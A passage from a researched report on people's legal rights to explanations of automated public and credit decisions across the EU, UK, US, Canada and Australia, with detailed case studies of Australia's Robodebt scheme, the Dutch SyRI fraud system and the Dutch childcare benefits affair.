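If an official considers a score alongside other evidence and reaches her own view, the decision is not solely automated, and the right that CK won generally doesn't apply. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, is meant to cover some of these cases. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about her, if the decision seriously affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

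This wording does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, their creditworthiness, and their visa and asylum applications. If the Canadian visa officer had worked for an EU country and used such a system, the applicant could in principle have asked what part it played.

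Article 86 is narrow in other respects. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, which a program that only follows rules written by people does not do. Fixed-rule systems like Colorado's, which wrongly denied patients Medicaid, would therefore probably fall outside the article, although they are the most common kind in some governments. A system on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a minor or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. That exemption might well cover a program that summarises files for officials.

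Article 86 also requires less explanation than the CJEU required for CK. A manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that the article gives no detailed instructions on how companies should comply. An agency might argue that "the system ranked your application as high risk, and an officer then reviewed your documents" covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

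For now, Article 86 has little or no practical effect, because the rules defining which systems are high-risk have been postponed for the uses on the Act's high-risk list. Those rules are in the first section of Chapter III, which also contains the high-risk duties. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and became applicable with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. According to the preamble, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

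People therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions that use high-risk systems, in a period when no system legally counts as high-risk. Officials foresaw this in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states about the original proposal. They said that provisions such as Article 86 might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". The final amendment kept the feature that led them to that conclusion.

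Some people will wait longer than December 2027. The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that introduced a risk score in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore have until that date to comply. The Act sets no final date for a private lender's unchanged system.

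Few people will request an explanation under Article 86 if they do not know that software was involved in a decision about them. Article 26(11) will separately require organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist such a decision. This duty is in Chapter III, so the amendment postponed it. Once it applies, it may do more than Article 86 itself to help people understand decisions.

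### The proposal to loosen Article 22

While the AI Act's right was not yet in effect, the European Commission proposed weakening the older right in the GDPR. A companion proposal from November 2025, also called the Digital Omnibus, would have rewritten Article 22 of that law. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new text would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to make clear that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Supporters in industry saw this as a clarification. It would have stopped refused borrowers from arguing that the lender could have used a loan officer.

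The member states have so far resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations on 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes appeared to be gone from the Council's draft. The proposal was still under negotiation in June. That month, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) criticised the Council from the opposite side, for cutting back the reform and leaving too much to regulators. Even if the proposal's original wording returned, it would mainly affect when an organisation may automate decisions, not the right to an explanation that CK won, which comes from Article 15.

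### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and its courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but do not have to follow it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions, except those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. In place of the ban, a new Article 22C requires organisations to have safeguards for informing people and hearing their challenges. Organisations have had to apply these safeguards since 5 February 2026 (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

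These safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if software strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose two claimants receive the same fraud score. A program automatically refuses one. An official studies the other's file, gives the score considerable weight and refuses her too. Article 22C does not entitle the second claimant to learn that the score existed, though she might find it if she thought to request a copy of her personal data.

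Huq argues that an older doctrine can partly fill the gap. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled on the education secretary's order that Tameside council go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep them, and the minister doubted that it could select pupils in time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock held that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the council could manage without those teachers. Public authorities have since had a duty, called the Tameside duty, to gather the information they need to answer the question they are legally required to consider.

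Huq reads the law as requiring an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation to inquire into the system as well as the individual's circumstances, so that it has some basis for believing the system is suitable and reliable. If the same duty applied to simple data matching, HMRC would have had to ask how well airline records capture people's return journeys before suspending Child Benefit because no return journey was recorded.

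The obstacle is that courts leave authorities a lot of freedom. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were sufficient, and it is not enough that further checks would have been sensible. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this test is demanding enough for AI and has suggested closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because once officials depend on a system, its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

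The duty gives people a ground for asking a court to quash a decision, but it doesn't give them an explanation. To use it, a person must first find out that software was involved and then bring a case. They may learn a great deal about the system from the evidence, but the authority owes that information to the court rather than to everyone it has scored.

### American notices of reasons

US credit law applies the same rules whether a loan officer or a program decides an application, so no one has to determine how much a human contributed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender who refuses an application must give the applicant the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and the regulation expressly rules out telling her only that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit report,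 the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If it used a credit score, it must also give her the score and the key factors that lowered it.

The lender sends the notice to an American applicant, so unlike CK, she does not need to know which article of which law to invoke. The notice can be sparse. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of employment" as a reason without indicating whether another six months in the job would have been enough. The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested would include that information.

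In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders may not just tick the nearest item on the official sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau has since retreated from making policy through such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. But the circulars only interpreted duties that Congress and Regulation B had already created, and those duties would remain even if the circulars were withdrawn. Neither the statute nor the regulation makes an exception for models that their owners can't explain. The consequences for a lender that ignores these duties are less certain than they were in 2023.

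The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments, which it treated as something close to property. Before stopping payments, officials had to give recipients timely and adequate notice of the reasons and a chance to answer. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court made the amount of process depend on what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes and how far extra safeguards would reduce them, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

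This test suits automated systems fairly well, although the justices did not have computers in mind. The more mistakes claimants could catch by seeing a program's rules, the stronger the case for showing them those rules. Benefit claimants have since used due process to challenge formulas that agencies would not disclose. But the Constitution does not specify what a notice must say about software. It also protects current recipients of a benefit more clearly than applicants, and it offers hardly any protection to foreigners seeking visas from abroad.

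### Canada's internal rules and Australia's privacy policies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more detail than most of these laws, and it covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. When a refusal involves a higher-impact system, the department must give a full explanation, including the software's role and the main factors behind the decision. For systems with the least impact, a general explanation on a website can be enough. The department assigns the impact level itself through an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards.

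The directive is legally weak because it is an instruction from the government to its own departments. It therefore does not cover provinces or private lenders, and a person who receives a poor explanation ordinarily cannot sue for a better one. She can ask a court to review the decision, but the judge will ask whether the reasons were reasonable, and in the visa case a few stock sentences met that standard.

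Australia's 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act creates a system-level duty. From 10 December 2026, most federal agencies and larger companies must describe their use of automation in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must set out the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to.

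Australia's law therefore goes further than Britain's Article 22C by covering assisted decisions. But it does not require the organisation to tell the individual anything. A claimant would have to find and read the agency's policy herself. Even if it said that the agency uses income and residence data to help assess eligibility, she would not know whether a program was used on her own claim.

Australians who want an explanation of an individual decision have to turn to older law. Under a 1977 statute on judicial review, people affected by many federal decisions can request a written statement of the findings, the evidence and the reasons. Automation can create difficulties here too. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a letter that appeared to let him off part of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. A computer produced the letter from details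 an official entered into a template, and the official didn't read it before it went out. Most of the appeal judges held that there had been no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, so the letter did not have the legal effect it appeared to have. The government has since considered broader reforms to automated decision-making in response to Robodebt.

### Entitlement is not evidence of understanding

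All these rules cover what organisations ought to tell people, so they don't show how much people have understood. CK had a final judgment in her favour and still could not find out why a company thought she couldn't pay €10 a month. Laws also tend to become more demanding as automation spreads, so a country's laws could improve while most people's understanding got worse. The table compares the entitlements as of December 2026.

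| Rule | Who is covered | What must be said | Must it be individual? | Do assisted decisions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Anyone seriously affected by a solely automated decision of an authority or company | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Yes | Generally no, but a score counts as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it |
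| EU: AI Act Article 86 (no practical effect before December 2027) | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision that used a listed high-risk system | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Yes |
| UK: Article 22C | People subject to a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes | No |
| US: credit notices | People whom a lender has refused credit | The specific main reasons, plus the source of any credit report and any score used | Yes | Yes |
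| US: constitutional due process | Mainly people about to lose a public benefit | The reasons, in time to answer them | Yes | Yes |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | People subject to federal decisions that a system makes or supports | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and the main factors in the decision | Yes, for refusals involving higher-impact systems | Yes |
| Australia: privacy-policy duty (from 10 December 2026) | People dealing with most federal agencies and larger companies | The kinds of data that programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or contribute to | No | Yes, if the program's part is substantially and directly related to the decision |

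## The Robodebt inquiry

Australian law was fairly clear that officials had to calculate a social security benefit from what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, used a different calculation to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that it was "neither fair nor legal".

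The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to figures from the Commission's report cited in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and in total it repaid or wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation.

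DHS had been comparing its records with the tax office's for years. The comparison turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. A compliance officer would read the file, contact the person and ask for payslips. If the person had none, the officer could use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. DHS guidelines let officers spread an annual income figure evenly across the year only after they had tried every other way of finding out what the person had earned.

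Robodebt made this last resort the normal response when someone didn't reply or gave incomplete information. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, according to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). DHS staff ran the process by hand from July 2015. The online version opened fully in September 2016, and DHS was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week. If a person did not respond, the program calculated the debt and issued the notice without an official's involvement, which made it an automated decision.

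### How averaging invented a debt

In an example with invented figures, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While she is out of work, she receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Since she has no earnings in those fortnights, she is entitled to the full $600 each time and owes nothing.

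The tax office has only her total for the year, $26,000, and her employer has given the whole year as her period of employment. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. At that income, each payment would have been lower by half of the $850 above the threshold, or $425. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $425 = $5,525. DHS could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to $6,077.50.

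Richard Glenn investigated complaints about federal agencies as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. His report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), describes the case of Ms H, who left her job in November 2010, moved house and then claimed unemployment benefit. Her former employer's tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services averaged her income over the year and billed her for $5,874.53. It cut the debt to zero after a manual reassessment. Its own files contained a note from December 2010 that Centrelink had confirmed with the employer that she had left.

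Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. If the woman in the example had been on the benefit all year and had failed to declare $300 a fortnight for half of it, she would owe 13 × $75 = $975. Her average would be $150 a fortnight, the most she could earn without losing any benefit, so the program would find no debt. DHS told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

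The mathematics is not difficult. The woman could have found the error from the one line of the calculation that showed her earning $1,000 in a fortnight when she was unemployed.

### What DHS told people

The first letters gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income information. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, the National Social Security Rights Network called "confirm" an extremely confusing word, because the tax office's annual figure was generally correct. Some people confirmed the figure, and others saw that it was right and assumed they could ignore the letter. In both cases, the Department of Human Services averaged the annual figure across fortnights.

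Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online on 22 October 2016, and the next day he received a letter saying he owed $3,777.43. He had no payslips, and his employer had gone out of business. DHS reduced the debt to zero in January, after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings. Glenn found that the portal did not clearly disclose averaging or explain that it could be inaccurate. According to the Commission, the debt notices didn't explain the calculation either. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

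Until 20 January 2017 the first letter also had no phone number for the compliance team. The Commission found that DHS staff had left the number out deliberately, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. People who rang Centrelink's general lines waited a long time, and the staff who answered often didn't know how the system worked. Mr J made three calls about a debt of $92.28, one lasting 47 minutes. DHS later acknowledged that several of its officers could not explain how the debt arose.

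Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours, and considered herself reasonably well educated. She could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings, so she accepted the tax office's figure, which resulted in a debt of $2,203.24. She asked for a reassessment online and received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the decision stood. A specialist eventually recalculated the debt from her payslips as $332.21. She told the Ombudsman's office that she still didn't understand why the debt had gone down, and DHS replied that it had explained the decision adequately.

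Ms D was lucky to have her payslips. DHS was asking about income from as long as five or six years earlier, but when the scheme started, the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. DHS still had the power to demand payroll records but no longer used it in these cases. Many people had also moved since they last claimed, so the letters went to old addresses, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. It was also unclear whether recipients had to answer, because the letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us" but DHS had not issued them under any of its legal powers to require information.

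DHS improved the letters from early 2017. It added the phone number, sent the first letter by registered post and allowed 28 days for a reply. The Australian Unemployed Workers' Union's advice sheet *Employment Income Confirmation* (2018) describes a letter asking people to "confirm or update" the tax office's figures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported significant progress on recommendations meant to make the system fairer and easier to understand. But DHS was still averaging income, and the debts were still unlawful. By then, people could have better understood what DHS wanted from them without learning that it had no right to calculate their debts this way.

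### What officials kept from everyone else

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015 included DSS's advice that the law would have to change. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that DHS would keep assessing income in the same way.

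When the Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, DSS supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought DHS could use averages as a last resort but cited no statute or case. DSS handed over the 2014 advice only when the office pressed for it. Glenn did not raise the question of legal authority in his report and wrote that the program's business rules accurately captured the legislation. Ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

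After an internal review, people with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In each case, DHS followed the tribunal's order for that person but kept averaging everybody else's income. It disagreed with the rulings but did not appeal them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so others with the same problem could not find them.

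Carney is a former member of the tribunal whose published criticism of averaging helped persuade another member to rule against it in 2018. He argues that the government chose not to appeal so that the rulings would not become known. The Commission said, more cautiously, that the lack of publication made the decisions easier to ignore. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 in all, reached the tribunal. He also reports that the details of the method remained unclear even to the legal aid solicitors and the experienced barrister, Peter Hanks, who worked on two later challenges in the Federal Court.

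Those challenges ended the scheme. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, DHS avoided a ruling by recalculating her debt as zero. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government settled the second case, Amato, that November, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show a debt existed.

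### Whether to blame the software

Scholars of Robodebt mostly agree about the harm but not about the cause. Automation increased the scale, since DHS had gone from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending that many notifications in a week. It also removed the compliance officer from the process, which the planned savings depended on. Some people received debts because they had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax office had the employer's name as McDonald's. An officer could have sorted that out by looking up the business number or making a phone call, and could probably have told the person what the problem was.

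Officials could have explained everything the software did in a sentence or two. They chose to leave out the phone number, and they chose not to mention averaging in the Cabinet proposal. Paul Henman, one of the scholars Carney cites, subtitled an article on the scheme "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". Another, Jacob Priergaard, traces the scheme to the budget process. DHS had to find savings but could not change welfare policy, which DSS controlled, so it could only make its services cheaper or its compliance checks tougher.

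The year before the online system opened helps to separate the two explanations. From July 2015, DHS staff worked through 100,000 cases by hand under the new rules. They no longer asked employers for records, and if someone failed to reply, staff did the averaging themselves. But their letters asked people to ring the compliance team. So the unlawful calculation and the burden of finding old payslips existed before the online system, while the phone number was left out of letters only once that system opened.

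Even the growth in scale was only partly due to the software. DHS handled about five times its former caseload in that year, presumably because averaging is much quicker than chasing payroll records. It then expected the online system to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016-17. On this evidence, officials were responsible for the method and for concealing it. Automation let them apply it to far more people and treat talking to those people as an avoidable cost. The evidence doesn't show whether people who dealt with staff in the first year understood their debts any better.

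### What an inquiry can establish

The Commission issued 180 notices requiring people to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. This evidence allowed it to establish why the letters had no phone number and what the lawyers had said before Cabinet approved the scheme, neither of which could be learned from the letters themselves. Compelled documents are of little use to the public, though, if the investigator does not disclose them. The Ombudsman's office had obtained the 2014 legal advice six years earlier and had doubts about whether averaging was lawful, but it left both the advice and its doubts out of its report.

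An inquiry like this is much weaker evidence about automation in general, because a scheme that raised correct debts and explained them well would never have led to a royal commission. The people in Glenn's case studies had all complained, so they may have had worse experiences than most. Nobody surveyed recipients to find out how many understood their debts, either under Robodebt or when DHS investigated cases the old way.

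The figures that do allow a comparison are hard to interpret. Glenn was reassured that about 20 per cent of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, much the same as before. But under the old process, an officer normally tried to get payroll records before deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, a person who couldn't find her payslips counted as a debtor, so many more of the debts could have been wrong even though the percentage was similar. DHS also noted after its 2015 pilot that few people had appealed. By then, reviewers had finished only eight of those appeals and had changed the result in seven. People who don't know how an authority calculated their debt have little reason to think an appeal would succeed.

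DHS had not marked which debts came from averaging, so to count the tribunal cases for the Commission, staff had to search files for earnings that were suspiciously identical every fortnight. Doing the same for internal reviews was not practical, and nobody knows how many people asked for a review and gave up when it failed.

### The recommendations on automation

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The commission said that an agency that automates decisions should give people a clear way to seek review and explain on its website, in plain language, that it uses automation and how the process works. The agency should also make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to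 consider having a body monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

A plain explanation of averaging would probably have helped Mr S, who could have entered his fortnightly earnings if he had known that they mattered. It is less clear that giving experts access to the rules would have helped, because the Ombudsman's office had already examined them and reported that they followed the law. The list of things for the new body to audit does not include legality, which the Commission addressed separately by recommending that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals and that the tribunal publish its significant social security decisions.

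In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It rejected a separate proposal to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. Carney warns that a future government could still keep a scheme's workings secret by confining them to such documents.

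The tribunal reforms have gone furthest. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (2024), a new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, and its members must report systemic problems they notice in agencies' decisions. The tribunal must also publish significant decisions. It had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025, and had completed 4,358 such cases by the end of June. That may be enough to prevent another run of hidden rulings, provided the tribunal chooses the right ones to publish.

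Progress on recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the department's consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement, and for including a question about how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about agencies' systems. The Commission's recommendation had no such qualification. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, published a statement on its use of automation in February 2025, but it identifies only the kinds of functions the agency may automate.

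In July 2026 the government said the Attorney-General would lead development of a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. As reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026), the announcement gave no details of what agencies would have to disclose or who would check. The separate duty to mention automation in privacy policies doesn't fill that gap.

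The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a more specific private member's bill on 7 September 2026. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to be open about where they use automated decisions, give officials the power to override high-risk ones, and create a fast right to review. She also cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, though the respondents were people she had consulted herself, many of them her constituents. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), a report on the bill, said the government had still made no commitment to introduce safeguards. That overlooks the July announcement, although the government had promised only to develop a framework and had not said it would legislate for one. A private member's bill would ordinarily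 need the government's support to pass.

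## Court cases over undisclosed models and rules

Robodebt ended after two welfare recipients went to court over a calculation that anyone could follow once they had seen it. A group of Dutch organisations sued over a fraud detection system and won without seeing its rules.

### How SyRI picked people out

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment ran SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) at the request of other public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the procedure in detail because the legislation set it out, but the legislation did not include the rules for picking people out.

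Dutch authorities had been linking records to detect fraud for about a decade before SyRI gained its own legal basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, officials compared the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with water companies' consumption figures. Someone who uses very little water may live elsewhere, but AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that the person may also be frugal, collect rainwater or have a broken meter.

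The regulations listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including people's work, taxes, property, debts, pensions, benefits, housing, education funding and past fines, and whether they had health insurance or had to take a civic integration course. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister to link their records. They had to name the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted to use. At the time of the case, the labour inspectorate had validated only one model, which it used for checks on whole neighbourhoods. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and then ran the records through the model.

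The model added points for each risk indicator a record matched, with more points for rarer indicators. A score that reached a preset cut-off was a potential hit. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown enormously within a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with several newly registered vehicles. In court, the government gave the example of a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple.

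The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who looked for false alarms and chose the cases that seemed worth investigating. The minister issued a risk report on each of these cases. A report could not be the only basis for a penalty, so any later decision to cut someone's benefit was at most an assisted one. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

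### What the government kept secret

The government would not disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew. According to AlgorithmWatch, the ministry had decided in 2017 to keep these details secret. The following year the political party D66 drafted a motion to have the algorithms published or, failing that, audited. The state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, strongly advised against filing it, and it never came to a vote.

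The government's argument is stronger for some indicators than for others. Someone who knew that officials were checking water use could leave a tap running. But if she knew they were comparing her household status across two benefits, she could avoid the flag only by making the two claims agree, which is presumably what the government wanted.

Secrecy also kept the court from learning what kind of software SyRI was. The claimants said that it used data mining and deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The government said that it compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court wrote that it could not tell whether this was correct, since it had no objectively verifiable information. Relying on what ministers had told parliament, it assumed that the ministry was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would have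 allowed deep learning. SyRI is therefore good evidence of opacity through secrecy, but hardly any evidence about models too complex to explain, since the software may have been simple.

Most people whose records went through SyRI had little chance of finding out. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. Municipalities could also send residents a model letter, but the law did not require it. Nobody had a duty to tell a person that SyRI had processed her data or that a risk report about her existed. She could ask to see the register if she knew it existed. Otherwise she would learn of the report only if an investigation followed.

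### The reasoning under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A government may interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life.

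The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud and that the scale of fraud justified action. The government's uncontested estimates included €153 million in social security fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had caught hardly anyone, but the judges did not require proof that the system worked. They also did not decide whether the law was clear enough for people to foresee its effects.

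The court found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance. Nobody outside the government could check the decision tree, because nobody outside could see how officials had chosen and tested the indicators. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and those whose data had not led to a report could not know whether the ministry had handled it properly. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Because the system used so much data, the court saw a risk that the model would connect fraud with low income or an immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. Analysts reviewed each hit, but this did not reassure the court because their method was also secret.

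The judges also objected that no independent body checked a project in advance. Each agency judged whether its own files were necessary, but nobody outside the participating bodies judged whether combining them all was proportionate. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It did not order the government to publish the models the claimants had requested, because they could seek those through a separate administrative procedure. It also refused to order all the data destroyed. The court might have accepted a secret model with better safeguards, since it faulted the law for lacking insight into the model "or at least" other protections to make up for it. A strong independent inspectorate might have been enough. That would have satisfied Edwards and Veale more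 than Vredenburgh, because the people named in risk reports would still not have known why they were named.

The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, though it thought a report significantly affected the person concerned even if no investigation followed. Three years later, the CJEU took up a similar question about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

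### The childcare benefits affair

Much more is known, mostly from inquiries, about a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used for childcare allowance. The authority paid parents the allowance in advance and, in the early years, sometimes checked claims up to five years later. After the media exposed a Bulgarian gang in 2013 that had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, the authority began to check more applications before paying.

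*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a self-learning model that selected which applications to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way had been improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

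Staff checked the selected applications by hand and could ask parents for more documents, so the model did not itself refuse anyone. The worst harm came from how the tax authority treated mistakes. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had not paid her full contribution to the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. In a hypothetical case, a mother who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her contribution would owe the full €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they would refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would have to pay about €417 a month for two years. If she couldn't pay, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

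A special team also targeted childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. The authority stopped payments to all parents who used these agencies, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually.

The inquiry called the information parents received "extremely limited". According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), people the authority had identified as fraudsters asked for years what they had done wrong and got no answer. A parent could not know whether the problem was a missing receipt, her childcare agency or a risk score. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused between 2004 and 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

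Amnesty blames a "black box system" for the lack of accountability, but the harshest part of the scheme, as with Robodebt, would have been easy to explain. The all-or-nothing rule was an interpretation of a statute, and officials could stop payments to everyone at an agency without scoring any parents. The model was certainly opaque to parents, and the staff who used it may well have found it hard to understand. The 2020 inquiry doesn't show how much the model contributed, because parliament had left risk profiles and blacklists out of the inquiry's remit.

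Parents could go to court, but for years this did little to help them. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019. The inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had helped to keep the ruthless practice going, beyond what the law required. It also found that the government had supplied information selectively, including in court files, to get a particular legal or political result. A judge who sees an incomplete file may uphold a decision that the full file would show to be wrong.

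A second inquiry looked at fraud policy more widely. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that agencies had ignored legal safeguards and passed on unsubstantiated risk scores, which made the consequences for people worse. It blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and said that the underlying patterns persisted. Its recommendations included better access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government. Many parents might have learned more from talking to an official than from a description of the model, provided that the official had the whole file and was willing to discuss it.

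### What the Netherlands does now

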